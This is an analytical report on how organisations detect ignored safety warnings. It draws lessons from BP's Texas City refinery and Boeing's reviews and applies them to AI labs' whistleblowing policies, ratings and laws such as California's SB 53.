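BST surveyed NASA a year after the loss of Columbia, so nobody knows how employees would have answered the same questions before the accident. At BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, consultants finished their survey in January 2005, before an explosion on 23 March killed 15 people and injured 180. Panels of outside experts later examined safety culture at BP and at the aircraft maker Boeing, with far more time than the consultants had.

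### The survey before the explosion

The refinery's manager, Don Parus, ordered the survey after a fatal accident in September 2004, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. He wanted the "brutal facts" about employees' attitudes. The consultants, the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, 69 of them supervisors, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

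Telos found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The consultants told managers that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people "closest to the valve". Senior contractors pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area didn't have. Employees told many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after they had reported them to their leaders, because "the unit cannot come down now". They thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Workers ranked "making money" first and "people" last among management's priorities, ISHN reports.

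The findings reached senior people quickly.

| Date in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Telos completed its report, whose findings the refinery's leaders accepted |
| 15 February | Refinery managers presented the main findings to two BP vice-presidents for refining, and proposed restoring $41 million of spending cuts in the 2006 budget |
| 20 February | The refinery's safety manager wrote in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening" |
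| 15 March | The refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", and that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences |
| 17 March | Parus summarised the Telos findings for all supervisors, and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" |
| 23 March | The refinery exploded |

In this case the workers' bad news reached BP's vice-presidents in under a month, but they did little with it. BP's refining executives had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and Parus had persuaded them to restore less than half of it. According to the CSB, BP's vice-president for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Less news reached BP's senior executives and board, and the company's regular safety reports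 to them did not mention the refinery's three major accidents of 2004.

BP had only two months between the Telos report and the explosion to repair an old refinery, so it would be unfair to judge the company only on its response to that report. But managers had received warnings about the equipment and the budget since 2002. The case also does not show that surveys can predict explosions. Telos did not name the unit that exploded, workers at other refineries may have been just as frightened without anything happening, and few people would remember the report if no explosion had followed it.

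### Why the injury rate looked good

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety is about keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, and its failures include leaks, fires and explosions. BP's executives judged both mainly by the injury rate, which US companies usually calculate as

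R = 200,000 × N / H

where N is the number of injuries serious enough to record and H is the number of hours worked. (A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year.) A death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches, and a leak that hurts nobody doesn't count at all.

Suppose a refinery's staff work 4 million hours a year and have 40 recordable injuries, none of them fatal, for a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours. The next year, they work the same hours and have 28 injuries, three of them fatal, and the refinery has twice as many leaks. The injury rate still falls to 1.4, which a manager can truthfully report as a record low.

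Something similar happened at Texas City, as the figures that the CSB collected show.

| Indicator | What it showed at Texas City |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Process safety tasks completed on time | Fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004 |
| Share of time the equipment was available to run | 79th of 82 US refineries in 2004 |

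BP had all of these figures, but it based managers' pay partly on the first. Until 2003, their bonuses also depended on finishing process safety tasks. The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP dropped that measure. In August 2004, the same manager told colleagues that process safety was easy to ignore because process accidents, though severe, were rare.

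An AI lab could make the same mistake by judging its safety from the harms it can count every week, such as offensive answers or user complaints. These matter, but they could halve while the lab's tests for dangerous capabilities got worse. The misconfigured cyberattack test would not appear in either count. Better indicators would be the share of dangerous-capability tests whose settings a second person has checked, the number of overdue fixes from past incidents, and the number of times a model reached a system it was not supposed to, which is a lab's closest equivalent to a leak.

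### The Baker Panel

In August 2005, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a trade union safety specialist and a professor of system safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined the safety culture of all five of BP's US refineries and the company's oversight of them, but did not investigate the explosion.

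The panel found no existing questionnaire that focused on process safety, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements. One was that workers usually leave minor process safety incidents and near misses unreported. Of the refineries' 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 percent) answered in May 2006. Response rates ranged from 65 percent at Whiting, in Indiana, to 76 percent at Texas City. To protect anonymity, the panel published no figures for groups of fewer than 15 people.

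A high response rate matters because it limits how wrong the result can be. If a share r of the workforce responds and a share p of those give a negative answer, the true share for the whole workforce must lie between

r·p and r·p + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't respond would have answered negatively, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. With a response rate of 72 percent and 20 percent negative answers, the limits are 14 and 42 percent. With NASA's 45 percent response rate and the same share of negative answers, they would be 9 and 64 percent. The true share is unlikely to be near either limit.

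No other company had used the questionnaire, so the panel couldn't compare BP's results with its competitors' and set its own standard. A result of 60 percent positive may be acceptable when a company asks whether people like their boss, but the panel thought a question about raising safety concerns deserved a stricter test. It recommended that managers pay attention when negative answers approached 20 percent, and particular attention above 25 percent. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but an AI lab could adopt similar ones before a survey, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a bad result was normal.

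The panel also analysed operators, maintenance technicians, engineers and two groups of managers separately, so that disagreements between ranks wouldn't be lost in a refinery's average. The refineries differed widely. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and a generally good one at Carson, in California. At Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established trust between managers and workers, though this seemed to be improving at Texas City and Whiting. Yet all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Trust evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, perhaps because people don't report what they no longer regard as a problem.

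BP's own reporting system hid such differences. Each refinery reported upward, but staff combined the figures along the way, so the refining and marketing division did not formally receive separate figures for each refinery. The panel concluded that executives either had not received information about problems at particular refineries or had not responded to it effectively. It saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith.

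### What the other evidence added

The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people, including BP's chief executive. About half were hourly workers. BP's lawyers attended the interviews of executives and senior refinery managers, but no lawyer, manager or union representative sat in on those of hourly workers. The panel believed that people in both groups were generally candid, but it had no way to know what the managers would have said without a lawyer present.

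The panel's staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents, and technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City, the panel relied largely on an audit that BP had agreed to in a settlement with the workplace safety regulator. At Whiting, the consultants found pressure building up between safety devices on a tower, where there should have been little or none, and considered it an imminent hazard. They then checked the operators' quarterly logs and found that every log for two years had shown the same fault in seven of the eight pairs of devices.

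The questionnaire and interviews probably wouldn't have revealed this, because the operators had written the bad news down and could honestly have said that they recorded problems. Texas City's records contained a similar example. According to the CSB, in more than three quarters of the startups in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower that overflowed had risen above the range of the instrument that measured it. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look it up in the computer's history. The employees who told Telos that they feared a catastrophe may not have counted it among the reasons for their fear.

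Documents can mislead too. In 2004, Texas City's managers introduced a "Just Culture" policy, under which they promised to punish deliberate rule-breaking but not honest mistakes. But employees told Telos that they felt blamed when they got hurt, and that investigations stopped too quickly at operator error. An assessor who read only the policy might have concluded that staff could safely admit errors. Comparing the policy with employees' accounts reveals a gap that neither would show alone.

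An assessor at an AI lab could use all three kinds of evidence to examine the misconfigured cyberattack test. A survey would show how many testers think reporting an invalid result is risky, and on which teams. Interviews would show what they fear and what happened the last time someone reported one. The test logs and drafts of the risk report would show how many invalid results there were and whether anyone corrected the text. If testers said they reported everything but the logs contained dozens of invalid results that nobody had mentioned, the assessor would know that the survey had measured the testers' good intentions rather than what they did.

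Interviews can also turn up a specific problem that no questionnaire asks about, but it takes many of them. If a share k of staff know of the problem and a share d of those would disclose it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees does so is

1 − (1 − k·d)ⁿ

Suppose 2 percent of a lab's staff know about the invalid score and half of them would tell an outsider. An assessor who interviews 30 staff at random has a 26 percent chance of hearing about it. With 112 interviews, the number Telos held, the chance is 68 percent, and with 700 the assessor is almost certain to hear about it. An AI lab may be too small for 700 interviews, but an assessor can do much better than random selection by starting with the people who run and review the tests.

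### Boeing

Congress ordered the review of Boeing after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene experts to review companies that certify parts of their own large airliners on the FAA's behalf. More than 1,000 Boeing employees do this work. They act for the FAA while Boeing pays them, so their position is similar to that of AI lab staff whose tests decide whether their employer may release a model.

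The FAA appointed 24 experts from bodies including NASA, trade unions and airlines, according to AirInsight's *FAA review panel to judge Boeing’s safety policy*. One of them, the aerospace lecturer Javier de Luis, had lost a sister in the second crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its findings are in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

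The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with staff of Boeing and the FAA. They also analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had already carried out, rather than running their own. This was cheaper, and the unions' surveys gave the panel a source that Boeing didn't control, but the panel could not choose the questions.

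The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Executives described a "safety journey" that had begun after the crashes, but many employees didn't know what the safety culture programme was for. Employees in all kinds of roles doubted that the company's new safety management system would last. Boeing had asked staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. Doubts about the company's priorities were also supported by documents, from which the panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

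Its findings on reporting channels were more specific:

- Employees did not trust the anonymity of Speak Up, an online portal that Boeing had launched in 2019 and named as a preferred way to report.
- A manager who decided someone's pay and promotion might also investigate that person's safety report, which made some employees hesitate.
- Employees were unsure which of several channels to use, and did not consistently hear what became of their reports.
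- Most took their concerns to their manager instead, and managers did not consistently enter them in the safety management system.
- Some of the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA said that their managers treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns about interference.

Employees' preference for managers over the portal may mean that they trust their own boss, which is good, or only that they trust the portal less. Either way, an outsider could learn little from the number of portal reports about how much bad news staff pass on. A lab that publishes only the number of reports made through its anonymous channel would have the same problem. It could fix this by requiring managers to log the concerns they hear in person, as the panel recommended to Boeing.

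A weakness of the report is that it gives hardly any numbers. The panel reported that "many" employees did not know about the safety programme and that "a majority" lacked a good grasp of two of its main ideas, but not how many distrusted Speak Up or feared retaliation. It acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative. Those methods are enough to identify a problem, but anyone who repeats the interviews in five years will struggle to tell whether trust has grown.

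### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the bolts. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) adds that nobody had made the required record of the removal, so no inspector checked the plug afterwards. None of the staff said they knew who had opened it.

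Managers at Boeing already knew about this problem. The company's instructions for removing parts had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years. Boeing had taken corrective actions, which the FAA accepted, but they did not work. In Westrum's terms, these were repeated local fixes to the same fault. A ten-year pattern is hard to see in a shorter record, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA keep its audit records for more than five years and let its inspectors use them.

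It is less clear whether reporting at Boeing has improved since the expert panel's review. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each. But Boeing could complete the recommendation to explain Speak Up's anonymity better by emailing all employees, who might still not believe their reports are anonymous. The NTSB tried to survey Boeing's safety culture during its own investigation, but a long work stoppage limited the survey, according to AvGeekery.

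According to OPB (2025), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive had made many safety improvements but needed to do more. The NTSB also concluded that Boeing needed accurate, continuing data about its safety culture. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA convene another independent panel to review that culture. The recommendation came only 16 months after the first panel reported, which suggests that the NTSB did not consider completed recommendations enough.

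### Access, compulsion, timing and publication

| | Baker Panel | Boeing expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Why the review took place | A federal agency urged BP to commission it | A law required it |
| Survey evidence | Its own survey, with 7,451 responses | Seven existing surveys |
| Interviews | More than 700 | More than 250 |
| Documents | More than 340,000 pages | More than 4,000 pages |
| Company lawyers | Attended senior managers' interviews | Briefed some employees before their interviews |
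| Start of work | Seven months after the explosion | Four years after the second crash |
| What it published | A full report with survey results for each refinery | A full report without Boeing's proprietary information |

The Boeing review was required by law, yet the Baker Panel at BP saw about 85 times as many pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that a legal mandate doesn't guarantee deep access. The Baker Panel couldn't force BP to hand over documents, and BP withheld some, including personnel files, legally privileged papers and certain emails. BP cooperated on most other things, probably because it had publicly promised to do everything possible to prevent another such accident. An AI lab that had not yet had a disaster would be under less pressure to be so open.

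At Boeing, the experts had to sign non-disclosure agreements, which prevented them from using assistants to go through the documents. When they asked for measurements of whether Boeing's changes had made its certification staff more independent, Boeing provided none. The panel treated this as a finding and concluded that the company was not actively checking whether the changes worked. Even if they have no power to make a lab hand over a document, other assessors could do the same by publishing a list of what they requested and did not get.

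Both panels started work after people had died, which gave staff new reasons to speak and managers new reasons to listen. By the time the Baker Panel ran its survey, 14 months after the explosion, BP had already begun to change. Telos wrote the shortest report of the three, with the fewest people and the least time, and was the only one to finish before a fatal accident drew attention to its subject. But BP released the report only after the explosion, so neither the regulator nor the contractors in the trailers near the tower, where all the deaths occurred, could act on its findings.

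### What happened to the last survey?

BP accepted all of the Baker Panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years, The Independent reported. The Telos findings had no such follow-up. Executives praised the refinery's response to them and raised its bonus scores. A safety assessor at Texas City on 18 March 2005 who asked only whether the refinery measured its safety culture would have been told, correctly, that it had just done so with unusual frankness.

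A better assessor would ask for the previous survey and find out:

- who received the full results, and who saw only a summary
- what the organisation decided to do, and which named person was responsible
- how much money and staff time it set aside
- what it had finished by the promised date
- whether the staff who raised the problem agree that it has gone

At Texas City, the answers would have been discouraging. The executives had seen the main findings, but the largest remedy under consideration was a request for money in the following year's budget. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33 percent of the actions arising from its earlier process safety investigations. These facts were available before the explosion and were easier to verify than anyone's state of mind.

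Completion rates can mislead because people can tick off an action without doing it. Telos had warned of this "check the box" habit, and the CSB later found that staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them. An assessor should therefore choose a few actions marked complete at random and look for the result. If an AI lab says it dealt with testers' complaints about rushed evaluations, the assessor can compare how many days testers had before each of the last three releases.

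The Boeing panel similarly asked the company to survey its safety culture periodically, return the results to leaders promptly, and report on corrective actions, for example quarterly, until each was complete. Follow-up also affects the next survey. A quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave the futility of speaking up as a reason for staying silent, and employees who have described their fears in detail and seen nothing change have more reason than most to think it futile. If a lab's response rate drops from one survey to the next, its leaders should check what they did about the first survey before concluding that staff have nothing to report.

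## What AI labs' published policies and the law reveal

Anyone can read what an AI lab publishes about how its staff may raise concerns, whereas few outsiders will ever get the access that the expert panels had at BP and Boeing. Several organisations have turned these published policies into ratings. But such policies are weak evidence of what staff experience. At Texas City, managers had promised not to punish honest mistakes, and employees still felt blamed when they got hurt.

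### Scoring the safety frameworks

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they give a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check each score against the quoted text.

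Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance section, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, and transparency.

xAI's framework earned 75 percent for speak-up culture, on the strength of short statements about anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. A criterion of average weight makes up 1/65 of the total, so a score of 75 percent on one adds only about 1.2 percentage points to a company's overall result. Still, it is a high mark for a few sentences. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what they have written. A promise of anonymous reporting doesn't tell the engineer who found the misconfigured cyberattack test who will read the report,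 how soon they will answer, or what happens if the reader is the executive in charge of the release.

A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance. The median governance score is 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. A lab could therefore raise its score substantially by copying its competitors' published commitments, without warnings reaching its leaders any sooner.

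Some of the missing commitments would be harder to fake. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Internal auditors and risk officers could receive bad news without having a stake in a release, and an outsider can check whether a company has appointed them.

### Publishing the policy, then the results

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, rates only how much a company discloses about its whistleblowing policy. Its page *AI Companies* defines the rating levels. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who can use it, what they can report, who investigates and how long that takes. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such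 as the number of reports and their outcomes.

When AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies covered that had published a whistleblowing policy. It had done so in October 2024, after a scandal over contracts that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one company, which he did not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

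This had changed somewhat by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the same companies and three Chinese ones.

| Company | What it had published by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, which it expanded from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework, first published in December 2025 |
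| Google DeepMind | No policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy, but not the whistleblower policy that the code mentions |
| xAI | A statement that staff have whistleblower protections |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel |

A published whistleblowing policy lets outsiders see where a warning is supposed to go. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer go to the company's president. The policy doesn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic said it handled under policies it had not yet published.

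OpenAI's first policy on raising concerns relied heavily on its legal team, whose job is to protect the company. The 2026 version gives a central role to a compliance team and sends AI safety concerns to subject experts and senior leaders, and possibly to a board committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company, but AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from lawyers and executives. The policy also has no information on how to appeal.

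Deadlines in a policy are useful because someone can check whether the lab met them. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the engineer reported the invalid score nine days before the release, OpenAI could meet both deadlines and still not give an update until three weeks after the release.

### Three indicators in the AI Safety Index

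The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has separate indicators for the transparency of a company's whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and the company's reporting culture and record. For quality, the institute rated policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items based on international standards and AI-specific concerns. The table gives its results for the four highest-scoring companies.

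| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0 overall, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero can mean that a company lacks a safeguard or that it has not told anyone about it.

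Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI despite having no public policy, because the institute also counted companies' answers to its own survey. Those answers may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them against the policy they describe. In the overall score, a well-drafted policy can also make up for missing evidence. Anthropic got full marks for its provisions on AI safety but none for oversight and quality checks, which include measuring whether the system works.

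xAI's results show how much depends on the rater's question. The framework that earned 75 percent from SaferAI for speak-up culture was among the kinds of evidence the institute considered, yet xAI scored zero on two-way anonymous reporting and zero on anti-retaliation provisions. The ratings don't contradict each other. SaferAI gave credit for making a promise, while the institute looked for details such as a list of forbidden reprisals and a secure way for investigators to question an anonymous reporter. But a regulator who took either number as a measure of xAI's culture would mostly be measuring how its documents were worded.

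Raters can also differ on seemingly simple facts. AIWI listed an anonymous channel with two-way communication as a strength of OpenAI's 2024 policy, but the institute gave OpenAI zero for this in 2026. OpenAI may have changed the wording, or the two organisations may have set different standards. Anyone using such scores to compare labs should have two people rate the same documents separately and publish how often they agree.

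To assess reporting culture, the institute looks at what happened to people who spoke up. Its standard of good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The survey standard is lenient, because a lab could meet it with 30 percent of staff disagreeing, whereas the Baker Panel wanted BP's managers to pay particular attention once negative answers passed 25 percent.

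Meta shows why the institute doesn't rely on policies alone. Its policies scored reasonably well, but it was also enforcing an agreement that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The institute concluded that this and other suppression of dissent undermined the policy scores. It also records that OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination, which the executive denies, and an outsider can't tell from the public record who is right.

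For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public record of retaliation, leaks or disputes over secrecy agreements. This could mean that none occurred, or that staff are too frightened to complain.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turns some of these good practices into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The duties on internal reporting apply to large frontier developers, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as those with gross revenue above $500 million. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) sets out what they must do:

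- provide a reasonable process for covered employees to report concerns anonymously
- update the person who reported every month on the investigation and any action taken
- share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those whom a report implicates
- give staff written notice of their rights every year

The quarterly duty is the closest the law comes to requiring that bad news travel upward, because it doesn't leave the decision to pass it on to each manager in the chain. But it may still be too slow. If directors get a summary every 91 days and an engineer reports a concern nine days before a release, there is only about a 10 percent chance (9/91) that the next summary reaches them before the release. Besides the quarterly summaries, a lab could send directors any concern about a coming release immediately.

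SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns only if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

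The engineer with the misconfigured test would have trouble meeting this standard. Because the test was invalid, the engineer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The engineer could instead argue that the lab is breaking its own safety framework, for which SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, especially since many frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate". A lab that wants to hear about faulty tests should therefore accept reports even when the law doesn't require it to.

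AIWI found that OpenAI's policy lets any employee use the anonymous channel for concerns under the Act, but doesn't mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or the annual notice. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, so a policy can understate what a company does as well as overstate it. An assessor could check by asking for the last four quarterly reports.

### Europe, other states and Congress

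The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They have been expected to comply since August 2025, and the European AI Office was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

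Measure 8.3 of the code, on healthy risk culture, includes the example of telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it readily available to them, for instance on the company's website. xAI has signed the code but hasn't published its policy. That isn't necessarily a breach, since a company can make a policy available to its workers without making it public. A regulator could test whether a company follows this example by asking a random sample of staff to find the policy and say who would receive a report.

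Illinois's SB 315 contains the same requirement as California's law for an anonymous channel and monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute. New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and Illinois laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues also describe New York as an exception to the usual rule that state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

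Three federal proposals were before Congress in August 2026: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, and the draft Great American AI Act. The first would protect employees of AI companies who warn of a serious and specific threat to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover reports made inside the company as well as to the authorities. The amendment would extend the protection to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but argue that they leave significant gaps.

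If the law protects only warnings of catastrophe, sensible employees will keep smaller concerns out of the lab's official channel, and the channel's records will be little help in judging how the lab handles everyday problems. But broad protection could let employees take trade secrets to a competitor under the guise of whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a secure government reporting office as a partial answer, because employees could then disclose a danger without making the details public.

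### A route that nobody uses

A policy shows that a reporting route exists, but AIWI's interviews with people at AI companies suggest that staff may not know about it or trust it. At Boeing, for example, most employees took their concerns to their managers rather than to the company's Speak Up portal.

Employees also have reason to be careful about raising concerns internally. AIWI warns that an internal policy may create no enforceable rights, since most US technology companies can dismiss staff at will. It also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to people who report financial misconduct. Three quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their company, and 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first.

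The second figure is high partly because most whistleblowers report internally first, so most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if the risk were the same for everyone. Suppose that 75 of 100 whistleblowers go to their company first and 25 go straight to the regulator. If 20 of the 100 suffer retaliation and 19 of those had gone to the company first, the risk is 19/75, or 25 percent, for internal reporters and 1/25, or 4 percent, for the others. Internal reporting would then be about six times as risky. The real ratio could be quite different, because people who win awards are not typical whistleblowers. Part of the gap also exists because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

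Documents are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a lab has no anonymous channel, or makes departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise it, outsiders can identify a definite obstacle to speaking up. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign such an agreement, and outsiders learned more from this about what employees could lose by speaking than they could have from any promise in a speak-up policy.

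### Figures that would show use

A lab would have to publish outcomes to show that staff use a reporting channel and that reports lead to action. The table gives invented figures for one lab over one year.

| Figure | Example | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | A rise can mean more problems or more trust |
| Anonymous reports | 24 of 40 | Staff may be afraid, or the anonymous form may just be convenient |
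| Substantiated reports | 12 of 32 closed cases | Investigators may dismiss valid concerns |
| Median time to a substantive reply | 12 days | A quick reply may settle nothing |
| Retaliation complaints from named reporters | 0 of 16 | People who fear retaliation may not complain about it |
| Named reporters who left within a year | 4 of 16 | They may have left for other reasons |

The lab should state whether its substantiation rate is a percentage of closed cases or of all reports. Twelve substantiated reports are 38 percent of the closed cases but 30 percent of all reports, and a lab could distort the first percentage by leaving difficult cases open for years.

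Sixteen named reporters are also too few to support firm conclusions. Even if one named reporter in ten made a retaliation complaint, there would be a 19 percent chance of seeing none among 16 (0.9¹⁶). The four departures are more worrying. If the lab normally loses 10 percent of its staff in a year, four or more of the 16 would leave by chance only about 7 percent of the time. This is a good reason for the board to find out why each of them left, though it doesn't prove retaliation.

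An AI lab could add the share of concerns about an unreleased model that it resolved before the release, a figure that matters less in most industries. The engineer's report would count against the lab if the model was released with the faulty score still in the risk report, even if someone had promptly acknowledged the concern. The lab would need only the dates of each report, the decision and the release.

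AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies have both more reports and fewer legal troubles, so a lab can't assume that more reports would make it safer. But the study gives boards another reason not to treat a low number of reports as an achievement.

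As of July 2026, no AI lab regularly published any of these figures. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for measuring the effectiveness of their reporting systems. Anthropic has come closest. It has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and arrange internal and external reviews, and AIWI says Anthropic informally gave METR some information about how much staff use its channel.

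Companies in other industries publish such statistics without obvious harm. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies did so, and the Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of good practice. A lab subject to SB 53 already has to gather its reports and responses for its directors every quarter, so it has done most of the work of counting them. A lab with only 40 reports a year would have to leave out details that could identify someone, for example by combining several years' figures for a small team.

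## What AI lab employees say, and how to ask them

No AI lab publishes figures on how much staff use its reporting channels, so outsiders depend largely on what employees choose to say. Some resign in public, sign open letters or talk to journalists. Their testimony is valuable because they have worked inside a lab, but they choose when to speak, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues would disagree. Researchers could use a survey to find out, but only if frightened staff trusted it enough to answer.

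### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that, according to AIWI, made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

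Until then, a researcher who found little public criticism from OpenAI's former staff might have concluded that they had few complaints. The contracts discouraged criticism and hid the reason for its absence. An assessor should ask for every exit agreement a lab has used in recent years before drawing conclusions from its former employees' silence.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned the same month. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. If so, leaders had heard his warnings before he left, and his complaint was about how they responded.

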